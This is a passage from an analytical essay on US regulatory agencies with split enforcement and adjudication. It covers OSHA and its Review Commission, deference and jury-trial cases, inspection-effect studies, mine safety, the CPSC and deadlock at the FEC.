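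OSHA counted 87 employees exposed to the hazard and charged Arcadian with a willful violation for each one, at $50,000 per violation, or $4.35 million in total. The maximum penalty for a single violation was $70,000. An OSHA official conceded in testimony that Arcadian needed to fix the hazard only once.

Two of the three commissioners ruled that there was one hazard and therefore one violation. They added, though the ruling did not require it, that even if OSHA's view had been reasonable, they did not have to defer to its interpretation of "this, or any other, statute." In their view, *Martin* covered only rules that OSHA had written itself, and the OSH Act gave the Commission the power to set penalties. Chairman Weisberg dissented, arguing that deciding how to charge an employer was central to OSHA's authority as prosecutor.

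Weisberg also objected to how the majority had tried to release the decision. Its two members signed it on April 27, 1995, the last day of one's term, before Weisberg had finished a dissent. Arcadian learned of the signed opinion and sued to force its release. The decision came out in September.

The Fifth Circuit's *Robert B. Reich, Secretary of Labor, Petitioner, v. Arcadian Corporation* (1997) upheld the result on a narrower ground. The court found the general duty clause unambiguous, so it did not need to decide which agency deserved deference. OSHA argued that a single $70,000 fine would not deter a large company. The court replied that Congress had set the maximum, and that the Commission could still consider the number of exposed workers when choosing a penalty below it.

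Mintz sees "little legitimate justification" for the Commission's position on deference, because *Martin* rested on OSHA's responsibility for policy, which covers the Act as well as the rules. The criticism is fair when applied to the Commission's broad claim about statutes. The ruling on the 87 penalties is much weaker evidence of obstruction, because an appeals court reached the same answer without deferring to the Commission.

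The D.C. Circuit (2020) later rejected the Commission's position on statutes. The Commission had thrown out a citation against the builder Kiewit under a rule on facilities for rinsing off chemicals, because OSHA had applied the rule to construction without first taking public comment. About nine years after the case began, the court held that OSHA's reading of the Act was reasonable and that the Commission had to defer to it.

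### What remains of deference

Two Supreme Court decisions have since reduced the value of OSHA's victories. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a case about veterans' benefits, the Court kept deference to agencies' readings of their own rules but made it harder to get. A judge must first try to interpret the rule using all the ordinary legal tools. If the rule is still ambiguous, the judge may defer only if the agency's reading is reasonable, represents its official and considered position, draws on its expertise, and does not unfairly surprise people.

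In the conveyor case, a published OSHA letter explaining why chains fail to keep hands away from rollers might meet this test. A reading that first appeared in an inspector's citation would be much less likely to meet it, though *Martin* had allowed courts to defer to such readings.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) went further for statutes by overruling *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A few months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Implications of Overruling Chevron for OSHA Enforcement Actions* (2024) had noted that the split already complicated *Chevron*'s application to OSHA. Now neither agency's view of the Act binds a court, which must find the best reading for itself. The 2020 decision that the Commission must defer to OSHA on the Act probably now has a weak legal basis, because it relied on OSHA's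 reading being reasonable.

The Fifth Circuit's *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2026) shows how much it can matter who decides what OSHA's rules mean. After a refinery explosion in 2021, an Exxon employee twice went into the burning unit to help firefighters close valves. Four health professionals diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder, but Exxon did not enter the disorder in its injury records. OSHA cited the company, and an administrative law judge upheld the citation and set a $691 penalty. The Commission did not review the ruling, so it became final.

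In July 2026 the court set aside the penalty and struck down OSHA's rule on recording mental illness. It acknowledged that "illnesses" in the Act could plausibly include mental ones, but decided that the best reading covered only physical ones. OSHA would have had a better chance under *Chevron*, where a permissible reading was enough. Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026) reports that a later petition asks the court to change only the remedy. OSHA and the Commission did not disagree in this case, so a unitary agency would have been just as exposed.

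| Question in a contested case | Who has the main say |
|---|---|
| Should OSHA bring or drop the case? | OSHA |
| What happened at the workplace? | The Commission, if substantial evidence supports its findings |
| What does an ambiguous OSHA rule mean? | OSHA, if its reading meets the conditions in *Kisor* |
| What does the OSH Act mean? | The courts |
| How large should a contested penalty be? | The Commission, up to the legal maximum |

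### Whether a jury should decide instead

Employers have also argued that no agency, however independent, should impose penalties without a jury. The Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury in many federal civil cases. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), two employers cited by OSHA after workers' deaths claimed this right. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that Congress could assign these cases to an agency because it had created new safety duties that did not exist in the common law developed by judges.

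*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) distinguished *Atlas Roofing* and narrowed its reach without overruling it. The Court held that the defendant had a right to a jury because the Securities and Exchange Commission's fraud charge closely resembled an old common-law claim. A detailed rule about conveyor guards has no obvious common-law counterpart, so OSHA is probably safest from jury-trial challenges when it enforces such rules.

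The general duty clause may be more vulnerable because OSHA itself argued in *Arcadian* that the clause embodied an employer's common-law duty of care toward each worker. The Commission called the comparison misleading because the Act aims to prevent injuries rather than compensate people, but an employer seeking a jury could now quote OSHA's argument against the agency.

In 2025, appeals courts split over whether *Jarkesy* also barred fines that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed on phone companies. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the FCC in June 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines*, 2026). The companies do not have to pay until the government sues and wins a fresh jury trial (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders*, 2026). The FCC's findings of fact are not conclusive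 either (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*, 2026).

This reasoning is of little help to OSHA, because the Review Commission's orders become final without a jury trial and an appeals court must accept its findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. OSHA's penalty system therefore still depends on *Atlas Roofing*. If the Court overruled it, Congress could copy the FCC's arrangement or have OSHA sue in federal court. Most cases would probably still settle, but employers could bargain harder because a jury trial would cost OSHA far more than a hearing.

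### Would a unitary OSHA have decided differently?

A treatise by Davis and Pierce, quoted by Mintz, ranks OSHA's "inefficient multi-agency structure" high among the explanations for its poor performance. Shapiro and McGarity's *Reorienting OSHA* (1989) lists OSHA's relationship with the Commission as one of its enforcement problems, along with too few inspectors and unrealistic fines.

Mintz agrees that the Commission has blocked important OSHA initiatives, but doubts that a unitary agency would have done much better. In a unitary agency, an independent administrative law judge would still hold the hearing, and the Secretary of Labor or another official would make the final decision, with legal limits on consulting the staff who prosecuted the case. Mintz sees no clear reason why this official would know more about safety than the commissioners do, or agree more often with OSHA. He adds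 that even people who wanted stricter enforcement had made no serious effort to end the split.

He is more convincing about expertise than about policy. A Secretary who had approved the policy of counting penalties by employee would be much more likely than an outside commission to uphold it. In a unitary OSHA, the Secretary could have upheld the respirator citation in 1986, and the parties would not have spent years arguing over which agency's interpretation deserved deference. The railway case could have ended in the 1970s. But a unitary OSHA would probably still have lost *Arcadian* in the Fifth Circuit, because the court considered the law clear.

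Even a statute as clear as the aviation law might not have ended the disputes completely. Mintz observes that the labor board's prosecutor has mostly accepted the board's authority over policy, while the Review Commission kept resisting OSHA's authority even after *Martin*. He suspects that people who judge cases find it harder than prosecutors do to leave policy to others.

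## How much the structure explains of OSHA's record

If the Labor Department had judged its own cases since 1971, OSHA would have won some of the disputes it lost, but it would not have had more inspectors. The Review Commission can affect OSHA's record only through the citations that reach it and what employers and inspectors expect it to do. Separating its effect from other causes requires a measurable definition of "weak". Five measures cover most of what OSHA's critics complain about: the number of inspectors per workplace, the size of fines, the time it takes to issue a new standard, the share of citations that employers contest, and OSHA's effect on injuries.

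### Inspectors, fines and the pace of rules

According to the AFL-CIO's 2026 annual report on workplace deaths, OSHA has 5.0 inspectors per million workers, the lowest figure in at least 45 years. At its present pace, it would need 191 years to inspect every workplace once (Georgetown University, *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*). OSHA also covers 85% more workplaces than it did 35 years ago, with a budget 10% smaller, according to the news site Common Dreams, which cites the same report.

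The federation has a stake in these numbers, but the government's own figures support the same conclusion. The table combines figures from OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* with OSHRC's estimate of 2024 inspections. The staff figures are full-time equivalents and include people who do not inspect.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement staff | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,375 | 34,346 |
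| 2025 | 1,271 | 30,283 |
| 2026 | 1,176 | 20,855 (planned) |
| 2027 (requested) | 1,072 | 22,040 (planned) |

Between 2025 and 2026, staff fell by about 7%, but planned inspections fell by 31%. The government shutdown in late 2025 may explain part of the gap. OSHA also wants its inspectors to spend more of each visit advising the employer. Health inspections, which take longer and cover hazards such as dust and chemicals, fell most sharply, from 5,026 to a planned 2,086.

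OSHA's fines are well below the legal maximum. In Wisconsin, the average penalty for a serious violation was $4,396, about 27% of the maximum, according to the AFL-CIO's *Releases 35th annual "Death on the Job" report*. *Liberalism at Work* reports a national average of $263 between 1973 and 1985, about 26% of the $1,000 maximum at the time. One state is limited evidence, but OSHA seems to have kept charging about a quarter of the maximum even as Congress raised it many times over. Total federal health and safety penalties also fell about 47% in 2025, according to figures from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate penalties, cited in Occupational Health & Safety's *National COSH Names Annual Dirty Dozen Employers* (2026).

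A fine of $4,396 once every 191 years comes to $23 a year. This understates the expected fine at dangerous workplaces, because OSHA goes where workers complain or get hurt, and about half its inspections are at construction sites. But an employer who expects an inspection every ten years faces only about $440 a year for a serious violation, which would not pay for much safety equipment.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant OSHA standards in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012). They took OSHA more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. By the late 1980s, OSHA had completed only 24 health standards for particular substances in 17 years. Shapiro and McGarity found that it had no standard, or an inadequate one, for more than half of the 110 workplace chemicals that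 the National Cancer Institute considered confirmed or suspected causes of cancer.

Employers contest fairly few citations, with about one case for every 19 inspections in fiscal 2025.

### Inspections prevent injuries anyway

In 2024, 5,070 American workers died from injuries on the job. A total like this cannot show whether OSHA works, because it also depends on technology, the state of the economy and how many people work in dangerous trades. Economists have therefore compared workplaces or industries that OSHA inspected more with those it inspected less.

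An early study by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (1979), compared industries from 1972 to 1975 and found no significant effect on injuries. Viscusi later found a modest effect using data up to 1983. The rules OSHA was enforcing may partly explain the weak early results. In its first year OSHA adopted more than 4,000 general standards that private groups had written, and in 1978 it revoked 982 of them as irrelevant to safety. If those rules were part of the problem, the consensus standards in the 1970 bargain did more harm to OSHA's early record than the separate tribunal did.

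Industry averages can also hide a real effect. If inspectors visit one plant in 50 and injuries there fall by 10%, the industry's average falls by only 0.2%, which no study could distinguish from chance. In *OSHA*, a review written for the television program FRONTLINE, Weil (2003) reported that studies of the whole economy found little effect, while studies of individual workplaces found that a first inspection could change an employer's behavior a good deal. Repeated visits to the same large plants did much less, but OSHA tended to make them, partly because unionized workers in large plants are more likely to complain.

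*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) has a much stronger design. The researchers compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but were not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and injury costs fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

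California runs its own program under the OSH Act, and its structure is even more divided than the federal one. A standards board adopts the rules, a separate division inspects workplaces, and an appeals board decides contested citations. This resembles the three-way split that the House voted for in 1970. California's inspectors still made workplaces safer, although they controlled neither the rules nor the appeals board. The study did not test structure, however, and a unified agency in California might have prevented more injuries.

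The federal program gave similar results. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA program that randomly selected workplaces with many injuries for inspection. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by sending the same number of inspectors where they would help most.

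These estimates give a rough idea of how many injuries the recent cuts may lead to. OSHA planned 13,491 fewer inspections for fiscal 2026 than it made in 2024. If each would have prevented 2.4 serious injuries, workers would suffer about 32,000 more over five years. The true number is probably lower, because many of the lost inspections would have been at small construction sites rather than at plants with long injury records. If the average visit is a quarter as effective, workers would still suffer about 8,000 more serious injuries.

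OSHA can also influence employers it never visits. In 2009, it began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson, one of the economists in both inspection studies, compared workplaces near employers just above the cutoff with those near employers just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. The two groups of employers had committed similar violations and paid similar fines, so publicity made the difference. An agency can issue a press release about a proposed penalty without waiting for a tribunal.

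The inspection studies measure the effect of a visit, so they cannot show how safe workplaces would be if OSHA had the staff to visit them all. They do show that OSHA's inspections work, and so that its design did not make it useless. OSHA is better described as a small agency that makes too few inspections.

### What the separate commission can account for

The Review Commission has no part in writing standards, hiring inspectors or choosing which workplaces they visit, and Congress sets the maximum fine. The Commission's separation from OSHA can therefore affect only contested cases and the bargaining around them.

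The split structure's clearest effect is delay, since employers can postpone repairs while they contest a citation. The commission can also reduce fines. Weil blames low penalties on inspectors' reluctance to propose large fines and employers' success in getting fines reduced on appeal. The two are connected, because an inspector who expects an appeal may well propose less. But a unitary agency would also have had to offer employers a hearing and defend its penalties in court, so the extra reduction from an outside tribunal is probably much smaller than the gap between the average fine and the maximum.

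The other division of 1970, which put the research institute NIOSH in a different department from OSHA, may have done as much damage to rulemaking. Shapiro and McGarity describe serious coordination problems. They cite congressional auditors who found in 1977 that the two agencies had different priorities and did not collect data together, and a former head of OSHA's health standards office who said that NIOSH's reports did not contain enough information to support a rule. Moe's claim about fragmentation therefore has more support if it covers the separation of the scientists as well as the judges. But unitary agencies struggled with this work too. Shapiro and McGarity note that no federal health and safety agency had regulated more than three controversial chemicals in a single year.

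### Why new standards take so long

To issue a standard, OSHA must identify the risk and show that the rule will reduce it and that employers have the technology and money to comply. It must also analyze the economic effects and answer public comments. Some scientific analyses need outside review, and a panel must consider the effects on small businesses if they could be heavy. Each step has a reasonable purpose, but together they can take longer than a presidential term.

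Shapiro and McGarity add a reason unrelated to procedure. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs before anyone can sell them, so a company that withholds information or causes delay usually hurts itself. OSHA regulates workplaces that are already running, so an industry saves money as long as it can delay a rule. Drug companies must also test their own products, while OSHA has to collect most of the evidence itself.

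The courts have added to the burden of proof. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit for benzene, which can cause leukemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1980 because OSHA had not first shown that the old limit left workers exposed to a significant risk. OSHA did not restore the lower limit until 1987. In 1989 it tried to avoid this case-by-case work by setting limits for 428 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992, in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, because the agency had not established the risk and a feasible remedy for each substance. These challenges go to the appeals courts without passing through the Review Commission.

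In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court also settled a question in OSHA's favor. The OSH Act did not define "feasible", and employers argued that OSHA must weigh a standard's costs against its benefits. The Court held that Congress had put workers' health above everything except what industry could achieve, so OSHA could not set a weaker limit just because the costs of a stricter one seemed to exceed its benefits.

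White House review has also slowed rules. From late 1975 to the end of the Ford administration, OSHA tried to issue 13 health standards, covering hazards such as arsenic, lead and noise. According to *Liberalism at Work*, the White House required a detailed economic justification for each, which used up the time of the agency's small staff, and OSHA issued only the coke oven standard. The Labor Department would have faced the same demand if it had judged its own cases, because the president's authority over rules does not depend on who hears appeals from citations.

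OSHA also changed leaders often. Shapiro and McGarity list six heads between April 1971 and May 1986, with vacancies totaling 29 months. If a standard takes seven years, the head who began it will probably leave before it is finished, and the next head may have other priorities.

The record changes so much from one administration to another that a fixed structure cannot be the main explanation. Under Nixon and Ford, OSHA issued four new permanent health standards in about six years. Under Carter, it issued six major ones in 1978 alone, with the same statute and commission. In fiscal 2025, OSHA published 24 proposals to loosen or remove rules, when its target was three proposals of any kind, and it planned 25 final rules for the following year. Many of the proposals were small changes to old standards, which need less analysis than a new limit on a dangerous chemical. But they show how quickly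 the agency can work when the White House wants the result and employers have little reason to object.

OSHA would find it hard to match that speed for a new protective standard. The office that writes standards had 72 staff in 2025 and 48 in 2026, and OSHA has requested 44 for 2027. The 2012 budget provided for 96, according to ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts*.

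### Budgets, spending riders and the people in charge

Congress has generally kept OSHA's budget small without cutting it deeply. Weil calculated that the agency's funding, adjusted for inflation, changed little from one president to the next between 1973 and 2002. Congressional Democrats resisted Reagan's cuts, and congressional Republicans resisted Clinton's increases. Bills to end surprise inspections failed, as did bills to raise fines and require safety committees. Weil describes the result as an equilibrium that protected OSHA from being gutted but also kept it from becoming effective.

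The recent losses fit this pattern less well. Congress gave OSHA $632 million in 2025 and $629 million in 2026, although the administration had asked for only $582 million for 2026. Total staff still fell from 1,962 in 2024 to 1,639 in 2026. The agency's head, David Keeling, told a group of senators that it had lost more than 180 inspectors and aimed to fill 180 vacancies, according to Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*. So most of the recent decline came from how the administration ran the agency, not from the appropriation. Congress may be less protective next year. Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets* reports that the committee accepted the administration's request to cut enforcement by nearly $33 million.

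Opponents have also used spending riders, which are conditions Congress attaches to an agency's yearly funding. In OSHA's first years, members of Congress introduced about a hundred bills a year to limit the agency, but Noble found that every substantive amendment to the OSH Act failed. Riders succeeded more often because annual spending bills have to pass, and few members will vote against one to save inspections at small shops.

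Two of these riders still apply. One bars OSHA from spending money to enforce any standard on a farm with ten or fewer employees and no temporary labor camp. The other, according to OSHA, exempts employers with ten or fewer workers from routine safety inspections if their industry's injury rate is below the national average. Inspectors may still visit these employers, but not the small farms, to look for health hazards or to respond to events such as a worker's complaint or a death.

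The Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA may have made nearly 500 inspections in 14 months that the second rider prohibits (*Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). When OSHA checked 27 of the files, it found that four inspections met none of the exceptions and attributed the other 23 to coding errors. These inspections are a small share of the roughly 30,000 that OSHA makes each year, so the rider matters mainly because it keeps OSHA from starting other inspections.

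Scholars disagree about how much hostile politics affected daily enforcement. Noble describes an agency that swung between nearly opposite policies, with Republican appointees preferring to cooperate with employers and Carter's appointees wanting to regulate them. But he also found that enforcement varied less than the writing of standards. Huber (2007), in *The Craft of Bureaucratic Neutrality*, offers an explanation for that steadiness. OSHA's leaders had few political friends, so they protected the agency by applying the law consistently from place to place, which Huber calls "strategic neutrality". If inspectors in one district go easy on a well-connected factory, other employers can complain of unfair treatment. Having all inspectors follow the same routine gives employers less reason to complain, and it also helps managers control inspectors they rarely see.

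The two accounts can be reconciled, since a new standard is a visible political decision while an inspection follows a manual. Huber's account also suggests that some of OSHA's caution was a deliberate survival strategy rather than a defect that Congress built into the agency. But it does not easily explain the planned fall in inspections since 2025. Neutrality may protect an agency from a hostile congressional committee but do little to protect it from a hostile administration that appoints its leaders.

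### Mine safety: the same split with stronger powers

Mine safety is the closest comparison, because Congress copied the split there but changed other parts of the design. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act), the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), also in the Labor Department, writes and enforces the rules, while the separate Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) judges contested cases. According to FMSHRC, its administrative law judges hear cases first, and its five members may review their decisions. Most of its cases are disputes over fines.

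| Question | OSH Act | Mine Act |
|---|---|---|
| How often must inspectors visit? | No required number | At least four times a year for an underground mine and twice for a surface mine |
| Who can stop dangerous work? | A federal judge, at the Labor Secretary's request | The inspector, who can order miners out |
| Must the employer fix the hazard during a contest? | Not if it contests the citation in good faith | Yes |
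| How many commissioners can call up a judge's ruling? | One | Two |
| Whose reading of a rule prevails? | The Act leaves it open | The Act leaves it open, but the Senate committee's report favors the Labor Secretary |

The difference in the last row has a weaker basis than the other four, which are in the text of the two laws. The Mine Act does not order the commission to defer to the Labor Secretary. However, the Senate committee that wrote the bill said in its report that the commission and the courts should give weight to the Secretary's interpretations, and courts have relied on that statement.

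Mine safety rules change how a contest affects workers. Suppose an inspector finds loose rock in the roof of a tunnel. If miners are in imminent danger, the inspector can clear the area at once, and the operator must then ask the commission to lift the order. If the hazard is less urgent, the inspector sets a deadline for the repair and can close the affected area if the operator misses it without good reason. The operator may still contest the citation, but the commission cannot suspend an ordinary citation while it considers the case. Contesting a citation can therefore delay the fine, but not the operator's legal duty to repair the roof.

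Mine operators filed contests anyway. Bloomberg Law reports that the mine commission received about 2,300 new cases a year from 2000 to 2005 and had about 1,400 pending on average. Enforcement became tougher in 2006. By 2009 the commission was receiving about 9,200 cases a year, and in 2010 more than 17,500 were pending before its judges, equal to over seven years of filings at the earlier rate. The backlog took about six years to build up and another four to reduce. Congress gave $18.2 million to the Labor Department and $3.8 million to the commission between July 2010 and July 2011 to help clear it.

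Operators benefited from delay even though they had to fix the hazards. MSHA sets higher fines for mines with worse records, but it does not count a contested violation until the case is final. An operator who contests everything can keep a clean official record for years. The backlog therefore weakened the deterrent against repeat violations, although it did less direct harm than the same delay would have under the OSH Act.

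The split was not the main cause of this backlog, since any agency that offered a hearing in each contested case would have run short of judges when the number of cases quadrupled. But separate agencies have separate budgets, so Congress and the Labor Department could strengthen enforcement without paying for the additional judges it would require. A single agency might have noticed the shortage sooner and could have moved money to fix it.

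The mine commission is in trouble again. The Trump administration fired one of its members, Moshe Marvit, in May 2026. It also closed the commission's Pittsburgh office and dismissed dozens of staff, including an administrative law judge. The commission had 55 employees in 2025. It was due to lose its quorum in August, when two other members' terms ended, and the president had named no replacements when Bloomberg Law reported the cuts. Replacements are harder to find because members must have expertise in mine safety. A lawyer for mine operators had cases before the dismissed judge and did not know whom to call about them.

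The lack of a quorum should do less damage there than at OSHA's commission, because it takes two members to order a review of a judge's ruling. A lone member therefore cannot stall a new case, and the ruling becomes final after 40 days. The loss of judges and staff is probably more serious, because it slows the first hearing, where most of the work happens.

Both commissions also face doubts about whether such tribunals are constitutional. In August 2026, a challenge to the mine commission ended because of procedural errors (Guillén, 2026, *Challenge to mine safety commission fizzles on procedural grounds*). A Missouri miner said his employer had fired him for talking to an inspector, and the company's side of the case was part of a wider campaign against judges who work inside the executive branch. The court did not settle the constitutional question, so another company can raise it.

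The comparison with MSHA does not isolate the effect of OSHA's split design. The United States has about 13,000 mines and millions of other workplaces, so Congress can require four inspections a year at each underground mine, but requiring the same for every shop and office would be absurdly expensive. Mining disasters also bring public attention and political support that a series of single deaths in warehouses does not. MSHA might have been the stronger agency under almost any structure.

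But MSHA's cases also go to a separate tribunal, and the agency can still inspect every mine several times a year, close a dangerous tunnel and make operators fix hazards while they appeal. A separate tribunal is therefore not enough to cripple a safety agency. The concessions that hurt OSHA most were low fines, the need for a judge's order to stop dangerous work, and the rule that lets an employer postpone repairs. Congress could have left out all three in 1970 and still given Javits his independent commission.

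## Similar bargains at other agencies, and tests across many

An agency's opponents can ask for terms other than a separate tribunal. At other agencies they have obtained slow procedures for writing rules, limits on what the agency may publish, a voting rule that lets either political party block a case, and a yearly chance to cut the budget.

### Product safety: slow rules and a right to advance notice

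Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to reduce injuries from household goods such as toys, ladders and lawn mowers. Consumer groups wanted an independent commission because they expected an ordinary department to be too friendly to industry. Manufacturers preferred no new regulator, and the Nixon administration wanted to keep the work inside the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The consumer groups got an independent commission, but the law made it hard for the commission to write rules. Moe described the commission's structure as "a means of political attack and defense" in a 1989 chapter, as quoted by Wikisum.

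Under the original procedure, the commission usually could not draft a safety standard itself. It had to invite outsiders to offer to write one, choose among the offers and wait for the draft. Trade associations had the engineers and money for this work, but consumer groups seldom did. Still, some supporters hoped the procedure would give consumers a voice, and one consumer group, Consumers Union, did draft the standard for power lawn mowers. The commission issued that standard in 1979, more than four years after asking for offers.

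In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to abolish the commission. Congress kept it but cut its budget and replaced the offer procedure with another burden. Before issuing a rule, the commission now has to show that the industry's voluntary standard would not reduce the risk enough, or that too few manufacturers would follow it. It must also find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk. Over the next three decades it issued about one rule every three years under this procedure. The heaviest burden therefore dates from 1981, when the agency's opponents held the White House, and not from the 1972 bargain.

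In a 2008 law passed after a series of toy recalls, Congress ordered the commission to set standards for cribs, strollers and other infant products, and exempted these rules from the findings required in 1981. The commission issued more than a dozen of these standards by 2015. The law also set deadlines and authorized more money, so the simpler procedure doesn't fully explain the faster pace. But the difference in speed is so large that the 1981 requirements were probably a main cause of the earlier delay.

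Manufacturers also obtained a limit on naming products in public. If the commission has reports that the hinge of a certain stroller cuts off children's fingertips, it generally has to send the company the text, wait 15 days and take reasonable steps to make sure the statement is accurate and fair before it names the stroller. If the company objects and the commission decides to publish anyway, the commission must notify the company again, and the company can ask a court to block publication. Information that a company itself reports about a hazard gets even stronger protection. Congress has added exceptions for urgent dangers and a public database of complaints, but the basic rule remains.

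Some check seems reasonable, because a false warning from the government can destroy a small company. But parents may keep using a product while lawyers argue over a press release. In 2019 the commission accidentally released data that included brand names, and journalists used it to link the Rock 'n Play, an inclined infant sleeper, to more than 30 deaths. The manufacturer recalled 4.7 million of the sleepers within days. The federal car safety agency publishes complaints by make and model without a comparable waiting period, and car companies have stayed in business.

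The commission's independence has held up less well than the manufacturers' protections. In May 2025 its three Democratic members voted to keep Department of Government Efficiency representatives, who had come to fire staff, out of its headquarters, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). President Trump fired all three commissioners that month. A district judge reinstated them, but the Fourth Circuit upheld the firings in September 2026, according to the same publication's *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026).

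The commission regained its quorum on September 8, when a second new member took office. In announcing this, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) claimed "unprecedented enforcement results". Former employees quoted in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever. Neither the agency's leaders nor its former employees are neutral judges. It is clearer that independence from the president, the consumer groups' main gain in the 1972 bargain, has lost most of its legal force, while manufacturers still have their right to advance notice.

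### Campaign finance: three members from each party and four votes to act

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits and disclosure rules for money in federal campaigns. The most important opponents of its creation were the people it would regulate. Wayne Hays, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the House committee that handled campaign law, fought an independent commission, but Congress could hardly refuse one after the Watergate scandal.

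Under the 1974 law, House and Senate leaders chose four of the commission's six voting members and the president chose two. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in 1976, and Congress then let the president nominate all six, subject to Senate approval (Garrett 2023, *Federal Election Commission*). No more than three members may belong to the same party, and most important actions require at least four votes.

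This rule applies at every stage of a case. Ravel (2017) describes the steps in *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, writing as a Democratic member of the commission. Four members must find "reason to believe" that someone may have broken the law before the staff can investigate. The commission then needs four votes again to find probable cause, to settle or to sue. If cases must pass four rounds of voting, each with a 90% chance of success, about 66% get through. At 70% a round, about 24% do. These figures are hypothetical and treat the rounds as independent, although real votes in one case are not, but they show why a modest rise in disagreement can stop many cases.

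For about 30 years the commission seldom deadlocked. The Washington Times (2012) compared the four years ending in 2007 with the four that followed. The Brennan Center, which favors stricter campaign finance rules, examined all 1,996 requests for formal legal advice that the commission received between 1975 and 2018. Their counts and Ravel's measure different things but show the same trend.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier deadlock rate | Later deadlock rate |
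|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Times | Votes on enforcement | 1% (four years ending in 2007) | More than 13% (next four years) |
| Brennan Center | Requests for legal advice | 4.9% a year (1975–2007) | 24.1% a year (2008–2018) |
| Ravel | Substantive votes in closed cases | 2.9% (2006) | 30% (2016) |

Total fines in these enforcement cases also fell, from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to $595,425 in 2016. The Republican commissioners replied that 86% of 394 votes in 2016 had bipartisan support. Ravel objected that their count included votes on minutes, personnel decisions and routine late-filing fines. Both counts can be accurate, but hers better measures how the commission handles disputed cases.

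The commissioners changed in 2008 but the voting rule did not, so the rule alone cannot explain the rise in deadlocks. Ravel blames a bloc of three Republicans who opposed much of the law they were supposed to enforce, and one of them, Lee Goodman, said that "Congress set this place up to gridlock." As long as each party appointed people who accepted the law, the rule mainly kept either side from prosecuting its rivals. Once one party's appointees disagreed with the law, they could use the rule to block enforcement.

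That does not make Goodman right about what Congress intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2009) describes the structure as a guard against partisan enforcement, which is a serious danger when an agency can investigate candidates. *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses two prominent reformers of recognizing this benefit only after Trump won a second term. The theory of political uncertainty would also predict their change of mind, since a veto looks more useful to people who have just lost power.

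California chose a different compromise for its campaign finance commission, which has five members, no more than three of them from one party. A full commission therefore cannot tie, but this arrangement does less to reassure the minority party than an even split would. The commission imposed nearly $900,000 in fines in 2016, more than the FEC did for the whole country, though it polices state and local politics.

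The four-vote rule can still allow policy to change, because three united commissioners need only one vote from the other side. AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) reproduced a report that one Democrat had joined three Republicans to loosen limits on how parties and outside groups raise and spend money.

The FEC has not had enough members to hold a vote since the spring of 2025. It had lost its quorum three times before, for about six months in 2008, nine months from August 2019 and five months in the second half of 2020. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the latest gap had lasted 19 months by December 2, 2026, the longest ever, and that the commission was likely to dismiss dozens of complaints. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases.

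The president nominated two people to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026, when only two commissioners remained (Perkins Coie, *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*, 2026). In November, former Republican commissioners were still pressing the Senate to confirm the nominees (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026). In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026), the commission's chair wrote that six members would be best, "but we’ll take four." With four members, every important decision would have to be unanimous.

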